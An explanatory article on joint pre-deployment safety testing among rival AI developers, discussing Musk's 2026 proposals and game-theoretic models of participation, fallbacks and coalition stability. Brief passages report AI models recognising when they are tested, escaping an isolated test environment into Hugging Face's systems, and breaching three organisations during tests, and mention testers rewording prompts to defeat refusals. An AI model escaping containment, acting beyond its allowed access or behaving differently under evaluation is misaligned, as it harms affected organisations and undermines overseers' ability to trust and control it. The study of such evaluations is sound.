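# Joint safety testing between competing AI developers: conditional commitments, fallbacks and participation

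## What joint safety testing between rival AI developers is

Joint safety testing is an arrangement in which competing AI developers run safety tests on each other's models, or on all their models together. The developers are those building the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The proposals of 2026 concern pre-deployment testing, which happens before a model reaches customers or the public. A developer that agrees lets its closest competitors look for faults in a product it is about to sell. It will usually want the same from them in return, so it tends to make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to act that binds only if named others act too.

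### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether and how a model could cause serious harm. The tester prepares a set of tasks, gives them to the model through a test harness (the software that poses the tasks, provides any tools the model needs and scores the result), and compares the scores with a level that would be cause for alarm. Some tasks measure dangerous abilities, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen or breaking into a company's servers. Others look for harmful tendencies, such as deceiving the user or working around restrictions when an opportunity comes up. A model that can write excellent attack code but reliably refuses to do so poses a different problem from one that attacks a server without being asked. Testers also try to defeat the model's safeguards, such as by rewording a forbidden request until the model stops refusing.

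Even a conscientious developer can miss faults in its own model. Its test writers often share assumptions with the people who trained the model, and a team that keeps adjusting a model to the same tests may end up with one that does well on those tests and little else. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, suggested in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. A rival's tests are written by people with different habits, and the developer has had no chance to tune its model to them.

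Testing by a rival helps less with another weakness of evaluations, which arises because models have begun to recognise when they are being tested. A competitor's test harness can look just as artificial as the developer's own. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats an evaluation as a game between a tester and a possibly misaligned AI, in which a well-designed test is one the AI cannot tell apart from real use.

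Outsiders have reason to doubt a developer's own safety results, because the developer loses money when a test delays a launch and chooses which results to publish. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and risk assessments, but Fortune (2025) reported that it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Independent testers help, but their access is limited. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and many share a single connection with a cap on its use. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, pointed out that companies grant this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". A large competitor depends less on other companies' goodwill and has its own engineers and computing power, but it also has a commercial reason to exaggerate what it finds.

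### Musk's proposals of July and September 2026

The best-known version of the idea comes from Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI. In an interview that The Economist published on 23 July 2026, he suggested that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, reports that Musk also said rivals should get a week or two of early access to new models, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would step in only if a company flagged a security problem and nobody was working to fix it. Musk doubted that officials who do not build frontier systems could judge whether a model is fit for release. But he endorsed a part-private, part-public regulator proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026),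 a summary of the same interview.

Elon Musk went further on 14 September, speaking by video link to the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reported that he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies as participants. If each of these eight or nine developers tests one new model from every other, the group has to run 56 or 72 separate evaluations.

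El Universal quotes Musk as wanting each company's safety test systems to evaluate the models of all the others. The transcript in 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, published for a Chinese financial news site, also describes every company running its own test harness on its rivals' models through an API, the connection by which outside software sends requests to a model. Some other accounts of the talk mention "a test harness", as if the companies would share one. Musk argued for variety on the ground that nobody can grade their own homework and that authors stop seeing the mistakes in their own books. But he also wanted the companies to release their testing tools as open source. That would bring the arrangement closer to a shared harness and let developers tune their models to tests they had already seen, which was the problem he was complaining about.

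According to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026), the tests should check whether a model could help make biological or nuclear weapons, act deceptively or behave as a malicious actor. A competitor could not veto a release, but it would warn the public if it found a fault that the developer left unfixed. Musk thought developers would be reluctant to ignore such a warning because they could face civil or criminal claims. When the host asked whether companies might use the tests to steal from each other, Musk answered that any attempt at distillation (training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities) would show up in the logs. He compared the scheme to the film industry's voluntary age ratings and, in 李's transcript, allowed that Congress might set up a regulator later.

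Musk himself said that none of the rivals had agreed, according to La Tercera. Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față* reports the same, but both outlets drew on CNBC, so they count as roughly one source. Musk's view that China would probably accept was a guess. His remarks, as reported, also leave out most of what an agreement would need: how many companies must join before any of them has to open a model, and what the others would do if one declined.

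### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

Developers can give each other access to models they have already released, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models* described that exercise as a rare collaboration. Because the public is already using these models, a bad finding can lead to a repair or a warning but cannot hold back the launch.

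Swapping access before release, as Musk asked, is a much larger concession, because a competitor sees the product and learns when it will launch. But the findings can arrive while the developer can still decide whether to release the model. Testing at this stage may still be too late for some dangers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal evaluation, its models had escaped an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in remarks quoted by Axios that a capable, misaligned model will do its harm in training or in internal tests.

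Developers can also pool their tests. Each contributes tasks and tools to a shared collection, then runs the shared tests in-house on its own models. This gives every developer a wider set of tests without giving competitors access to unreleased models, but each developer still evaluates its own models.

Developers that pool results tell one another what they found in their separate tests. The closest existing arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that its members do not show each other unreleased models, and that xAI is not a member. Sharing test results or information about vulnerabilities and threats requires far less of a company than giving rivals access to its models, so a developer's willingness to share them is weak evidence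 that it would accept joint testing.

### Why a developer might refuse: two payoff tables

Game theory is the study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. Suppose two developers, A and B, are each deciding whether to join a testing agreement. Joining lowers a developer's own payoff by 10, through staff time, delay and exposure of its model to a competitor. It also raises both developers' payoffs by 6, because a dangerous model that testers catch early does not cause a scandal or a hasty law that affects the whole industry. The numbers are invented and only their order matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes the same caution about its own tables. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

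| Prisoner's dilemma | B joins | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 2, 2 | −4, 6 |
| **A refuses** | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

If B joins, A gets 2 by joining and 6 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets −4 by joining and 0 by refusing. A is therefore better off by 4 if it refuses, whatever B does, and B's position is the same. Both refuse and get 0, although if both joined, each would get 2. Joining is a dominated action, one that is worse than some alternative in every case. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates the classical prediction that rational players never choose a dominated action.

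Now suppose each developer gains a further 8 if both join, perhaps because large customers trust a safety claim only when the main competitors have checked one another. This changes only the cell in which both join.

| Stag hunt | B joins | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 10, 10 | −4, 6 |
| **A refuses** | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. In this game, A does better by joining if B joins (10 against 6) and by refusing if B refuses (0 against −4), so joint participation and joint refusal can both last. With these payoffs, joining is the better bet for A as soon as it thinks B is more likely than not to join. In the first table, confidence in B doesn't give A a reason to join, because A gains by refusing even when it is certain B will join.

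The difference between the tables is the 4 that a developer gains by refusing when the other joins. Joining becomes the better choice in that situation if mutual testing is worth more than 4 extra to each side, or if a developer that stays out loses more than 4, for example because members keep their findings to themselves or customers avoid models that no rival has tested. However, a developer that skips a two-week test and launches first may win customers it then keeps, and a close race makes those two weeks more valuable. Repetition also matters, since these companies release models repeatedly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) observes that the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity can make the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like those of a stag hunt. It adds that the stag hunt is easier to solve, because every adjustment that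 solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt.

Researchers disagree about which game fits AI development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This does little to settle which game fits pre-deployment testing, since testing is a safe practice that also costs time in a capability race. *Against racing to AGI* disputes the use of the prisoner's dilemma for capability races, arguing that supporters of racing overrate the prize and underrate the risks, so racing is not in a developer's own interest.

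In the model behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a developer's best choice depends on the size of the accident risk. Two developers that always work safely earn 59 each. If one always cuts corners against a safe rival, it earns 121.6 multiplied by its chance of escaping an accident that would wipe out all its earnings, and the safe rival earns 5.4. If both cut corners, they earn 68 each, multiplied by the same chance. When the accident risk is below about 0.515, cutting corners is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 0.515 and 0.921, each developer does best by matching the other, as in the stag hunt, and above 0.921 safety is always the better choice. The payoffs form a true prisoner's dilemma only when the risk is between about 0.13 and 0.515, because below that range two reckless developers earn more than two safe ones.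 The race is invented, and its developers choose between safe and unsafe development, not whether to test jointly. Still, 0.515 is a very high risk, and developers who put their own chance of disaster well below a half would need some other reason to join, such as customers, law or the prospect of retaliation.

### Acting alone and being bound

The game so far is non-cooperative. The developers can talk, but nothing holds them to a promise, so an agreement lasts only while each of them prefers to keep it. In a cooperative game, players can make binding agreements, such as enforceable contracts, and the question is which players will form a group and how they will share the gains. With the numbers in the first table, a contract that penalized a developer by more than 4 for refusing to test after signing would be enough to keep both testing. But nobody can make a developer sign, so the decision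 to enter a binding agreement is itself a move in a non-cooperative game.

An opt-in rule, which sets when the signatories' commitments take effect, links the two games. Suppose that neither developer is bound until both have signed. A developer that signs alone then gets 0, instead of the −4 it would have got by testing alone. Signing can no longer leave it worse off than not signing, and if the other developer also signs, it gets 2 instead of 0. The prisoner's dilemma remains, but the rule removes the two outcomes in which only one developer tests.

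Game theorists have studied conditional commitments in an idealized form, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* traces the approach to work by Tennenholtz in 2004 and by Kalai and colleagues in 2010, who used it to model commitments among institutions as well as software. For example, a program might join the testing if the other program is identical to it and refuse otherwise. If both developers submit this program, both join, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. A program carries out its instructions automatically, but a company's board can change its mind, so a real agreement needs a contract or something else that deters backing out.

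The "otherwise" in that program is a fallback, which states in advance what each party will do if a developer refuses, leaves or breaks the agreement. The fallback can decide the outcome by itself. Suppose A announces that it will open its models to testing whether or not B joins. B then gets 6 by refusing and 2 by joining, so it refuses. If A instead announces that it will stop if B refuses, B gets 0 by refusing and 2 by joining, so it joins. B has good reason to believe this announcement, since A would rather stop than test alone. With only two developers, this fallback ends the testing, so the one that refused can't benefit from it. In a group of eight or nine, the others may well continue testing after one refuses, and that developer still benefits from any safety their work produces.

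## Working out what each developer gains and loses by joining

A developer deciding whether to join has to compare what it will lose by joining with what it will gain from the tests, counting only the benefits it wouldn't get by staying out.

### What joining costs

The first cost is delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why an early release is worth money. Users' prompts and corrections help improve the model, which attracts more users. A developer with better models in-house can build the next one faster. Customers who have built an assistant into their work find it expensive to switch.

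A delay of a week or two may hurt a lab less than this suggests. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal labs competing for a commercial prize. In its baseline, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If one lab alone fell two weeks behind, its chance of winning would drop from 33.3% to about 32.5%. If it lost two weeks on each of six releases and never caught up, its chance would be about 28.5%. Gan did not measure the 1.08 but chose it to make the labs in his model race at an assumed speed. However, only differences in timing matter in his formula, so if all three labs waited the same two weeks, each would still have a one-in-three chance.

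Testing also takes staff and computing time that developers would otherwise use to serve customers or work on their next model. If each of four developers tests one new model from each of the others, the group runs 12 evaluations. Each developer carries out three and supports the three that the others run on its own model.

Joining also exposes the model and its launch date to competitors, which might try to distill the model unless access is well controlled. Finally, the tests leave a written record of faults. A developer that releases a model after receiving that record can't easily plead ignorance in court if someone is harmed.

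### Which benefits outsiders receive too

A member learns about faults in its own model while it can still fix them cheaply. Most of that benefit stays with the member, but some can reach outsiders because rival models resemble one another. Choi and colleagues represent this resemblance as a correlation between the risks of two firms' products. If each product has a 10% chance of being unsafe and the correlation is 0.5, finding that one is unsafe raises the chance that the other is too to 55%. An outsider that hears of a fault in a member's model knows where to look in its own without paying for a test.

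Fewer accidents help every developer, including those that refused to test. Credibility is harder for non-members to share, because a hospital or bank that wants a model examined by its maker's competitors has to buy from a member.

The events of summer 2026 suggest how far the damage from an accident can spread. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The longest delay in Musk's proposal is also two weeks. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency,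 confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry was already under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The disclosure can't have started it, so the inquiry is weak evidence that two companies' accidents hurt the whole industry. It does show that regulators treat the leading developers as a group, and every company in it has to spend time and money answering. Still, the company that had the accident faced the clearest consequences. The Senate investigation into the breach, which Axios covered in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), concerned OpenAI alone.

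The incidents also raise a doubt about the benefit, because in both companies' cases the models did the damage during evaluations. Twelve more evaluations on competitors' computers would mean twelve more chances for a badly isolated test to go wrong.

### The four-developer example

Suppose there are four developers. Each one that joins loses 10 and, by having its model tested, gives a benefit of 4 to every developer, itself included. The 10 is net of any benefit that only the member receives, and the 4 is the shared benefit, mainly fewer accidents. If *k* developers join, each member gets 4*k* − 10 and each outsider gets 4*k*.

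| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | – | 24 |

Each developer that joins gives up 10 and creates 16 in benefits, split equally among the four developers, so the group gains 6. The joiner receives only 4 of the 16, which leaves it 6 worse off than if it had stayed out, however many others are in. If all four have joined and one leaves, the leaver's net gain rises from 6 to 12 and the other three drop to 2 each. If nothing else changes, each developer refuses to join and all four get 0.

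This is a prisoner's dilemma with four players. If the net cost of joining fell below 4, for instance because customers began to pay well for models that rivals had checked, joining would be worthwhile for each developer whatever the others did.

A flat cost of 10 leaves out the effect of timing. Suppose instead that 7 of the 10 is fixed and each outsider takes 1 from every member by launching first. When all four developers join, none loses customers, and each gets 9 instead of the 6 it would get with a flat cost. A developer that leaves gets 12 plus the 3 it takes from the others, for a total of 15, which is still 6 more than it would get by staying.

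### A leader with more to lose

The developer with the best model gives up the most by joining, since its lead is larger and its secrets are worth more to rivals. If it loses 18 by joining while the others still lose 10 each, then when all four join, the leader gains 16 and loses 18, for a net of −2. It would be better off with no agreement, so it refuses.

If each of the other three transfers 1 to the leader, the leader gets 1 and they get 5 each, so all four do better than with no agreement. The transfer could be money or a loan of engineers or computing time. The others could instead agree to a lighter test burden for the leader. If this cuts the leader's cost from 18 to 15 and the tests remain as useful, the leader gets 1 and the others keep their 6. But if the lighter tests make the leader's participation worth only 3 to each developer instead of 4, the leader just breaks even and the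 others get 5 each.

Both remedies work only if the leader's refusal would end the agreement. If the other three would test without it, the leader gets 12 by staying out. They would have to pay it 14 to match that, but they gain only 4 each, or 12 in all, from its joining. On these numbers, the four developers together do slightly better if the leader stays out (a total of 18 against 16), because its participation costs 18 and yields 16. Including it raises the total only if testing its model is worth more than 4.5 to each developer. That is quite plausible, since the most capable model is probably the one that could do the most harm.

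### Releasing too early, and waiting for a rival

The example takes its payoffs as given, but economists have tried to derive them from competition. Choi and colleagues model two equal firms, each with an AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. The test may miss a fault but never flags a safe product. Once a product is released, everyone learns whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A safe product earns 1 per period for a firm with the market to itself, while an unsafe one causes a disaster for which the firm pays. If one firm releases a safe product first, it keeps more than half the market after the other enters.

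Suppose that tests catch every fault, each product has a 52% chance of being unsafe, and the correlation is 0.5. Suppose also that a disaster costs as much as a safe product earns in one period, and that the two periods count equally. Releasing at once then loses 0.04 on average (0.48 − 0.52), so two firms that could agree would both test first.

Whether a firm acting on its own releases early depends on the market share it would secure by doing so. The gain from being early is the chance that both products are safe, about 0.355, multiplied by the amount by which that share exceeds one half. With a share of 55%, the gain is about 0.018, less than the first-period loss of 0.04 that a firm bears if only it releases early, so both firms wait. With 70%, the gain is about 0.071, and each firm releases early whatever the other does. With 60%, the gain is about 0.036, so neither firm would release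 early if it expected the other to wait. But each will if it expects the other to, because two early firms split the loss and bear only 0.02 each. If both release early, each earns about 0.282, compared with 0.302 if both wait.

Choi and colleagues call the 60% case a race driven by fear of missing out. An agreed testing period would help most in this case, because a firm that can be sure its rival is waiting has no reason to rush. They add that equal firms only have to coordinate to reach the best joint outcome, without any payments. In the 70% case, coordination is not enough, because each firm would still gain by breaking the agreement.

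When the two products carry the same risk and private tests are poor, each firm instead prefers to let the other release first and watch what happens. Sometimes neither releases, because a firm that released alone would be worse off, even though their combined profit would be higher if at least one released. Joint testing creates a similar temptation, because the more alike two models are, the more a developer learns from published tests of its rival's model and the less it needs to submit its own.

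Better tests reduce each firm's incentive to release early, but they do not always lead firms to do what would suit them jointly. As tests improve, the firms may reach a point where both would be better off if both waited, but each still prefers to release early, so they race. The model does not include a decision to share test results, so it applies only indirectly to joint testing. It does give a reason to ask a developer, before inviting it to join, how much market share it expects to lose by waiting two weeks.

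### Prizes, shared risk and the number of rivals

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries rather than two companies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking on most economically or militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets a prize *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because the danger is greater. If only one country accelerates, the other still reaches AGI first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

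Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this increase is more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. For example, if *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the expected prize rises by 16. With *c* = 10, two cautious countries get 60 each, but either could get 66 by accelerating alone. With *c* = 20, accelerating alone would give it only 56.

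A change in the perceived danger can therefore turn one game into the other. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the risks and a way to verify each other's actions. Joint tests could help with both, if the same findings persuade rivals that *c* is closer to 20 than to 10. A smaller prize would also favor restraint. The RAND report mentions that minor accidents might provoke a backlash that reduces the advantage of being first. If *A* fell to 60, the gain from accelerating would be 8, and restraint would be stable even with *c* = 10.

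The RAND model assumes that a single reckless country is enough to impose the whole harm on both, whereas in the four-developer example each additional member makes everyone somewhat safer. The example's result changes if testing instead protects nobody unless all four join, and then gives each developer 16. If all four join, each still gets 6, but a developer that leaves now gets 0 instead of 12, so nobody wants to leave. Whether joint testing is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes from the least careful developer or adds up across all of them.

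The pressure to hurry can grow when there are more than two competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms rises, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. By the same reasoning, a developer that stays out of joint testing is still exposed to its rivals' accidents.

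Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result about very dangerous races. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen that would end both firms' profits. Only racing is stable when the hazard is low. Racing and holding back are both stable at intermediate levels, and racing is not stable at high levels. For example, if safety research advances at 60% of the maximum speed of development and joint racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety research once the hazard from racing exceeds about 4% a year. That alone does not remove a firm's temptation to go faster.

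Fudenberg and Koh find that enough danger stops the race, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe firms that race towards an outcome they expect to be bad for them. In the first model, two firms watch and respond to each other's moves. In the second, firms commit to a fixed plan, and the bleakest result arises only when there are enough of them. The group Musk named has eight or nine developers, but they watch each other, as in the first model. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden until release, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Pre-deployment testing would reveal capabilities sooner. The exposure that each developer counts as a loss might therefore make the whole group less inclined to race.

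The models also differ on what happens when one company slows down alone. According to the University of Chicago account, rivals should slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the winner's prize relative to what each surviving lab is worth without it. If the labs start out equal, a small slowdown by one leads its rivals to slow down only if that ratio exceeds *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs. This threshold is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 48 for eight, and below it rivals speed up. A developer that opens its models first, hoping to set an example, cannot count on being followed, especially in a large group.

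Gan's results also suggest that some of the safety benefit would be lost. His baseline assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, that chance falls to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 61%, which brings the chance of catastrophe back up to 66% and erases about a quarter of the improvement. These numbers come from a scenario in a single-author preprint, and joint testing is not the same as more productive research, but the effect could run in the same direction. If faster development cut the benefit in the example from 4 to 3, full participation would give each developer 2 instead of 6, and each member of a group of three would lose 1.

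### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five factors that make cooperation between developers more likely: trust that the others will cooperate, a large gain when everyone does, a small loss for a developer that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that takes advantage of the rest, and a large loss when nobody cooperates. In the four-developer example, some of these factors matter much more than others.

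As in the two-developer prisoner's dilemma, trusting the others to join doesn't by itself give a developer a reason to join. A larger gain from full participation can, provided that the gain depends on everyone joining. Suppose, as in the stag hunt, that big customers pay each developer 8 more once all four models have been tested. Each developer then gets 14 if everyone joins and 12 if it leaves while the others stay, so nobody leaves. Trust now matters, because a developer should join only if it thinks the chance that all three others will join is above 75%. Being 90% sure of each one isn't enough if their decisions are independent, because the chance that all three join is then only about 73%.

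Reducing the loss from cooperating alone makes joint testing easier to start. An opt-in rule would spare a lone signatory its loss of 6, but without the extra 8, a member could still raise its payoff from 6 to 12 by leaving once testing was running.

The threat of a heavy loss if nobody joins does little to increase participation. Suppose a government will impose rules that reduce each developer's payoff by 8 unless at least one of them joins. One developer then has a reason to join, since joining alone gives it −6 rather than −8. The other three can stay out and get 4 each, so each developer would prefer someone else to volunteer. To have a stronger effect, the threat would have to apply to every developer that refuses, even if another joins.

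That leaves the gain from taking advantage, which in the example is the 12 that an outsider gets while three others test. Members could make leaving unattractive by cutting this gain by more than half, to less than 6. They can keep their findings to themselves, but they can't stop an outsider from benefiting when accidents become rarer. If the outsider's model has a fault that the members have already found in theirs, withholding the warning also makes an accident more likely, and the members would suffer from it too.

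## Setting the fallback for a developer that refuses or leaves

In the four-developer example, an outsider gets 12 only if the other three go on testing. A developer deciding whether to join compares what it would get as a member with what it would get if it refused, and its rivals have a lot of control over the second amount. They can do little about the loss from a two-week delay, but they can decide, and announce in advance, what they will do if a developer refuses.

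### The disagreement point

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash studied two parties that can both gain from an agreement but must agree on how to share the gain. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they get if the talks fail. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, such as that no available gain is wasted and that parties in identical positions get identical shares. The only settlement that meets all his conditions maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If the parties can pay each other, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever the agreement adds to the total.

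In the prisoner's dilemma with two developers, A and B get 2 each if both join and 0 each if neither does. The agreement adds 4, which they split equally. Suppose a government laboratory offers to test A's model if the talks fail, and that this is worth 1 to A. The agreement then adds only 3. Splitting that equally gives A 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and B 1.5, so B pays A 0.5 or takes on more of the testing. A contributes the same as before but gets better terms because it would lose less if the talks failed.

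### Carrying on, stopping or withholding

Suppose all four developers have joined and one of them, D, is thinking of leaving. If the other three would carry on and share their findings with everyone, D gets 12 by leaving instead of 6 by staying, so it leaves. The three still get 2 each, which is better than nothing, so D can expect them to continue.

If the three announce that they would stop testing without D, and D believes them, it will stay, because it would get 0 by leaving. But a threat is credible only if carrying it out would still be in the threatener's interest when the time came. This one is not credible, because each of the three would lose the 2 it could still get by continuing to test. The threat may still have some force, since 2 is small and a company might give it up rather than let a rival take advantage. The members could also sign a contract that charges each of them more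 than 2 for testing after a departure, but a contract that penalises safety testing would be hard to defend to a regulator or to their own staff.

The three could instead keep testing but withhold their findings from D. D then stays only if losing the findings removes more than half of its benefit of 12, which depends on where that benefit comes from. If 8 comes from fewer accidents and 4 from learning about faults, the members can withhold only the 4, and D still gains 2 by leaving. If 5 comes from fewer accidents and 7 from learning about faults, D loses 1 by leaving, so it stays.

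Withholding warnings hurts the members less than stopping does, but the threat to do so isn't always credible either. Suppose that not warning D makes an accident likely enough to lower each member's payoff by 1. Once D has left, each of the three remaining members gets 1 if they stay silent and 2 if they warn D, so they have a reason to warn it.

The choice of fallback also affects how much D can demand for its membership. With four parties that can pay each other, Nash's rule gives each its disagreement payoff plus a quarter of what the full agreement adds. Full participation is worth 24 in total.

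| If D stays out, the other three | D gets outside | Each of the three gets | D's share of a bargained deal | Share of each of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop testing | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| carry on and withhold half of D's benefit | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| carry on and share everything | 12 | 2 | 13.5 | 3.5 |

If the other three would share everything, D can ask each of them for 2.5 just to do the same testing as they do. Any of the four could make this demand, but they cannot all get it, because four shares of 13.5 come to 54 and there is only 24 to divide. The advantage goes to the developer that first convinces the others it will stay out, so announcing a generous fallback before anyone has signed encourages developers to compete to refuse first.

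In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let each party choose a threat before bargaining and assumed that something would force it to carry out the threat if they failed to agree. Nothing forces AI developers to carry out their fallbacks, so a fallback improves a developer's terms only to the extent that the others believe the developer would follow through.

### Why three members stay and a fourth does not

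Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties, where a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost while every country shares the benefit. *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, 1993) and *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Scott Barrett, 1994) used a stability test from research on cartels. An agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The test assumes that when a member leaves, the rest stay together and do whatever is best for them as a group.

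On this test, an agreement among all four developers is unstable, because the three that remain after a departure would carry on.

An agreement among three developers is stable. If one leaves, the remaining two would get −2 each by testing, so they stop, and the leaver's payoff falls from 2 to 0. The fourth developer gets 12 outside the agreement and would get only 6 by joining, so it stays out. The threat to stop testing was weak when four had joined, but with three it is enough to keep them all in, even if nobody announces it.

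If joining costs *c* and each tested model is worth *b* to every developer, a group of *k* developers gains by testing when *kb* is more than *c*. The stable size is the smallest *k* that meets this condition. With *c* = 10 and *b* = 4, *c*/*b* is 2.5, so the stable size is 3. Raising *b* to 6 lowers the stable size to 2, so fewer developers can end up joining when each tested model is worth more.

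| Benefit of each tested model to every developer | Stable number of members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total, out of the possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | – | 8 of 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 18 of 24 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 28 of 56 |

All four developers join only when testing is barely worth the effort, because then the other three would stop if one left. When testing is worth more, a smaller group will continue alone, so others can stay out with less risk of ending the testing. Barrett reached a similar conclusion about treaties. In his models, an agreement can attract many countries when full cooperation would gain them little over acting separately, but when it would gain them a lot, the treaty achieves only a small part of that gain.

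The number of developers makes this worse. If nine developers faced the same cost and benefit, three would still be the stable number. Six outsiders would then get 12 each, and the group would have 78 out of a possible 234. (This assumes that membership still costs 10, although members of a larger group would have more models to test.)

All of this depends on each tested model adding the same benefit. If testing protects nobody until all four developers join, an agreement among them is stable.

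Carraro and Siniscalco found that members can enlarge a stable group by paying outsiders to join, and that the gains from the larger group can fund the payments. In the example, D's entry raises the payoff of each of the three members from 2 to 6. If each pays D 2.5, D gets 13.5 instead of 12 and the members keep 3.5 each. But D's entry also makes the group unstable, because a paying member could then leave and get 12 if the other three carried on. As Carraro and Siniscalco recognised, expansion by payment therefore needs some commitment from the original members.

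### Will the others stay together?

The argument so far assumes that when one member leaves, the others stay together. Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, called this the delta model and compared it with a gamma model, in which a group exists only while everyone it was meant to include agrees to it. Under the gamma model, a single departure dissolves the group, and each former member then acts alone.

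In the example, D gets 12 for leaving under the delta assumption. Under the gamma assumption, it gets 0, because a developer acting alone always does better by refusing to test.

Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens (1997) applied the gamma assumption to pollution in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*. They also allowed several countries to leave together and cooperate among themselves. The core contains the agreements that no group of members, of any size, can improve on by leaving. Chander and Tulkens showed that full cooperation can be in the core if countries make suitable payments to one another. In the four-developer example, full cooperation is in the core without payments, because each member gets 6 by staying and less by leaving. A developer that leaves alone gets 0. Two that leave together also get 0 each, since a pair would lose by testing, and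 three that leave together get 2 each.

The objection to the gamma assumption is that the three remaining developers would give up 2 each for no obvious reason, since they could sign a new agreement the next day. One defence is that dissolving the group may be a temporary tactic. If it brings the fourth member back, each of the three gets 6 per release instead of 2, so the gain might outweigh the loss from a short stoppage. Another defence is that a departure may destroy the others' confidence in one another.

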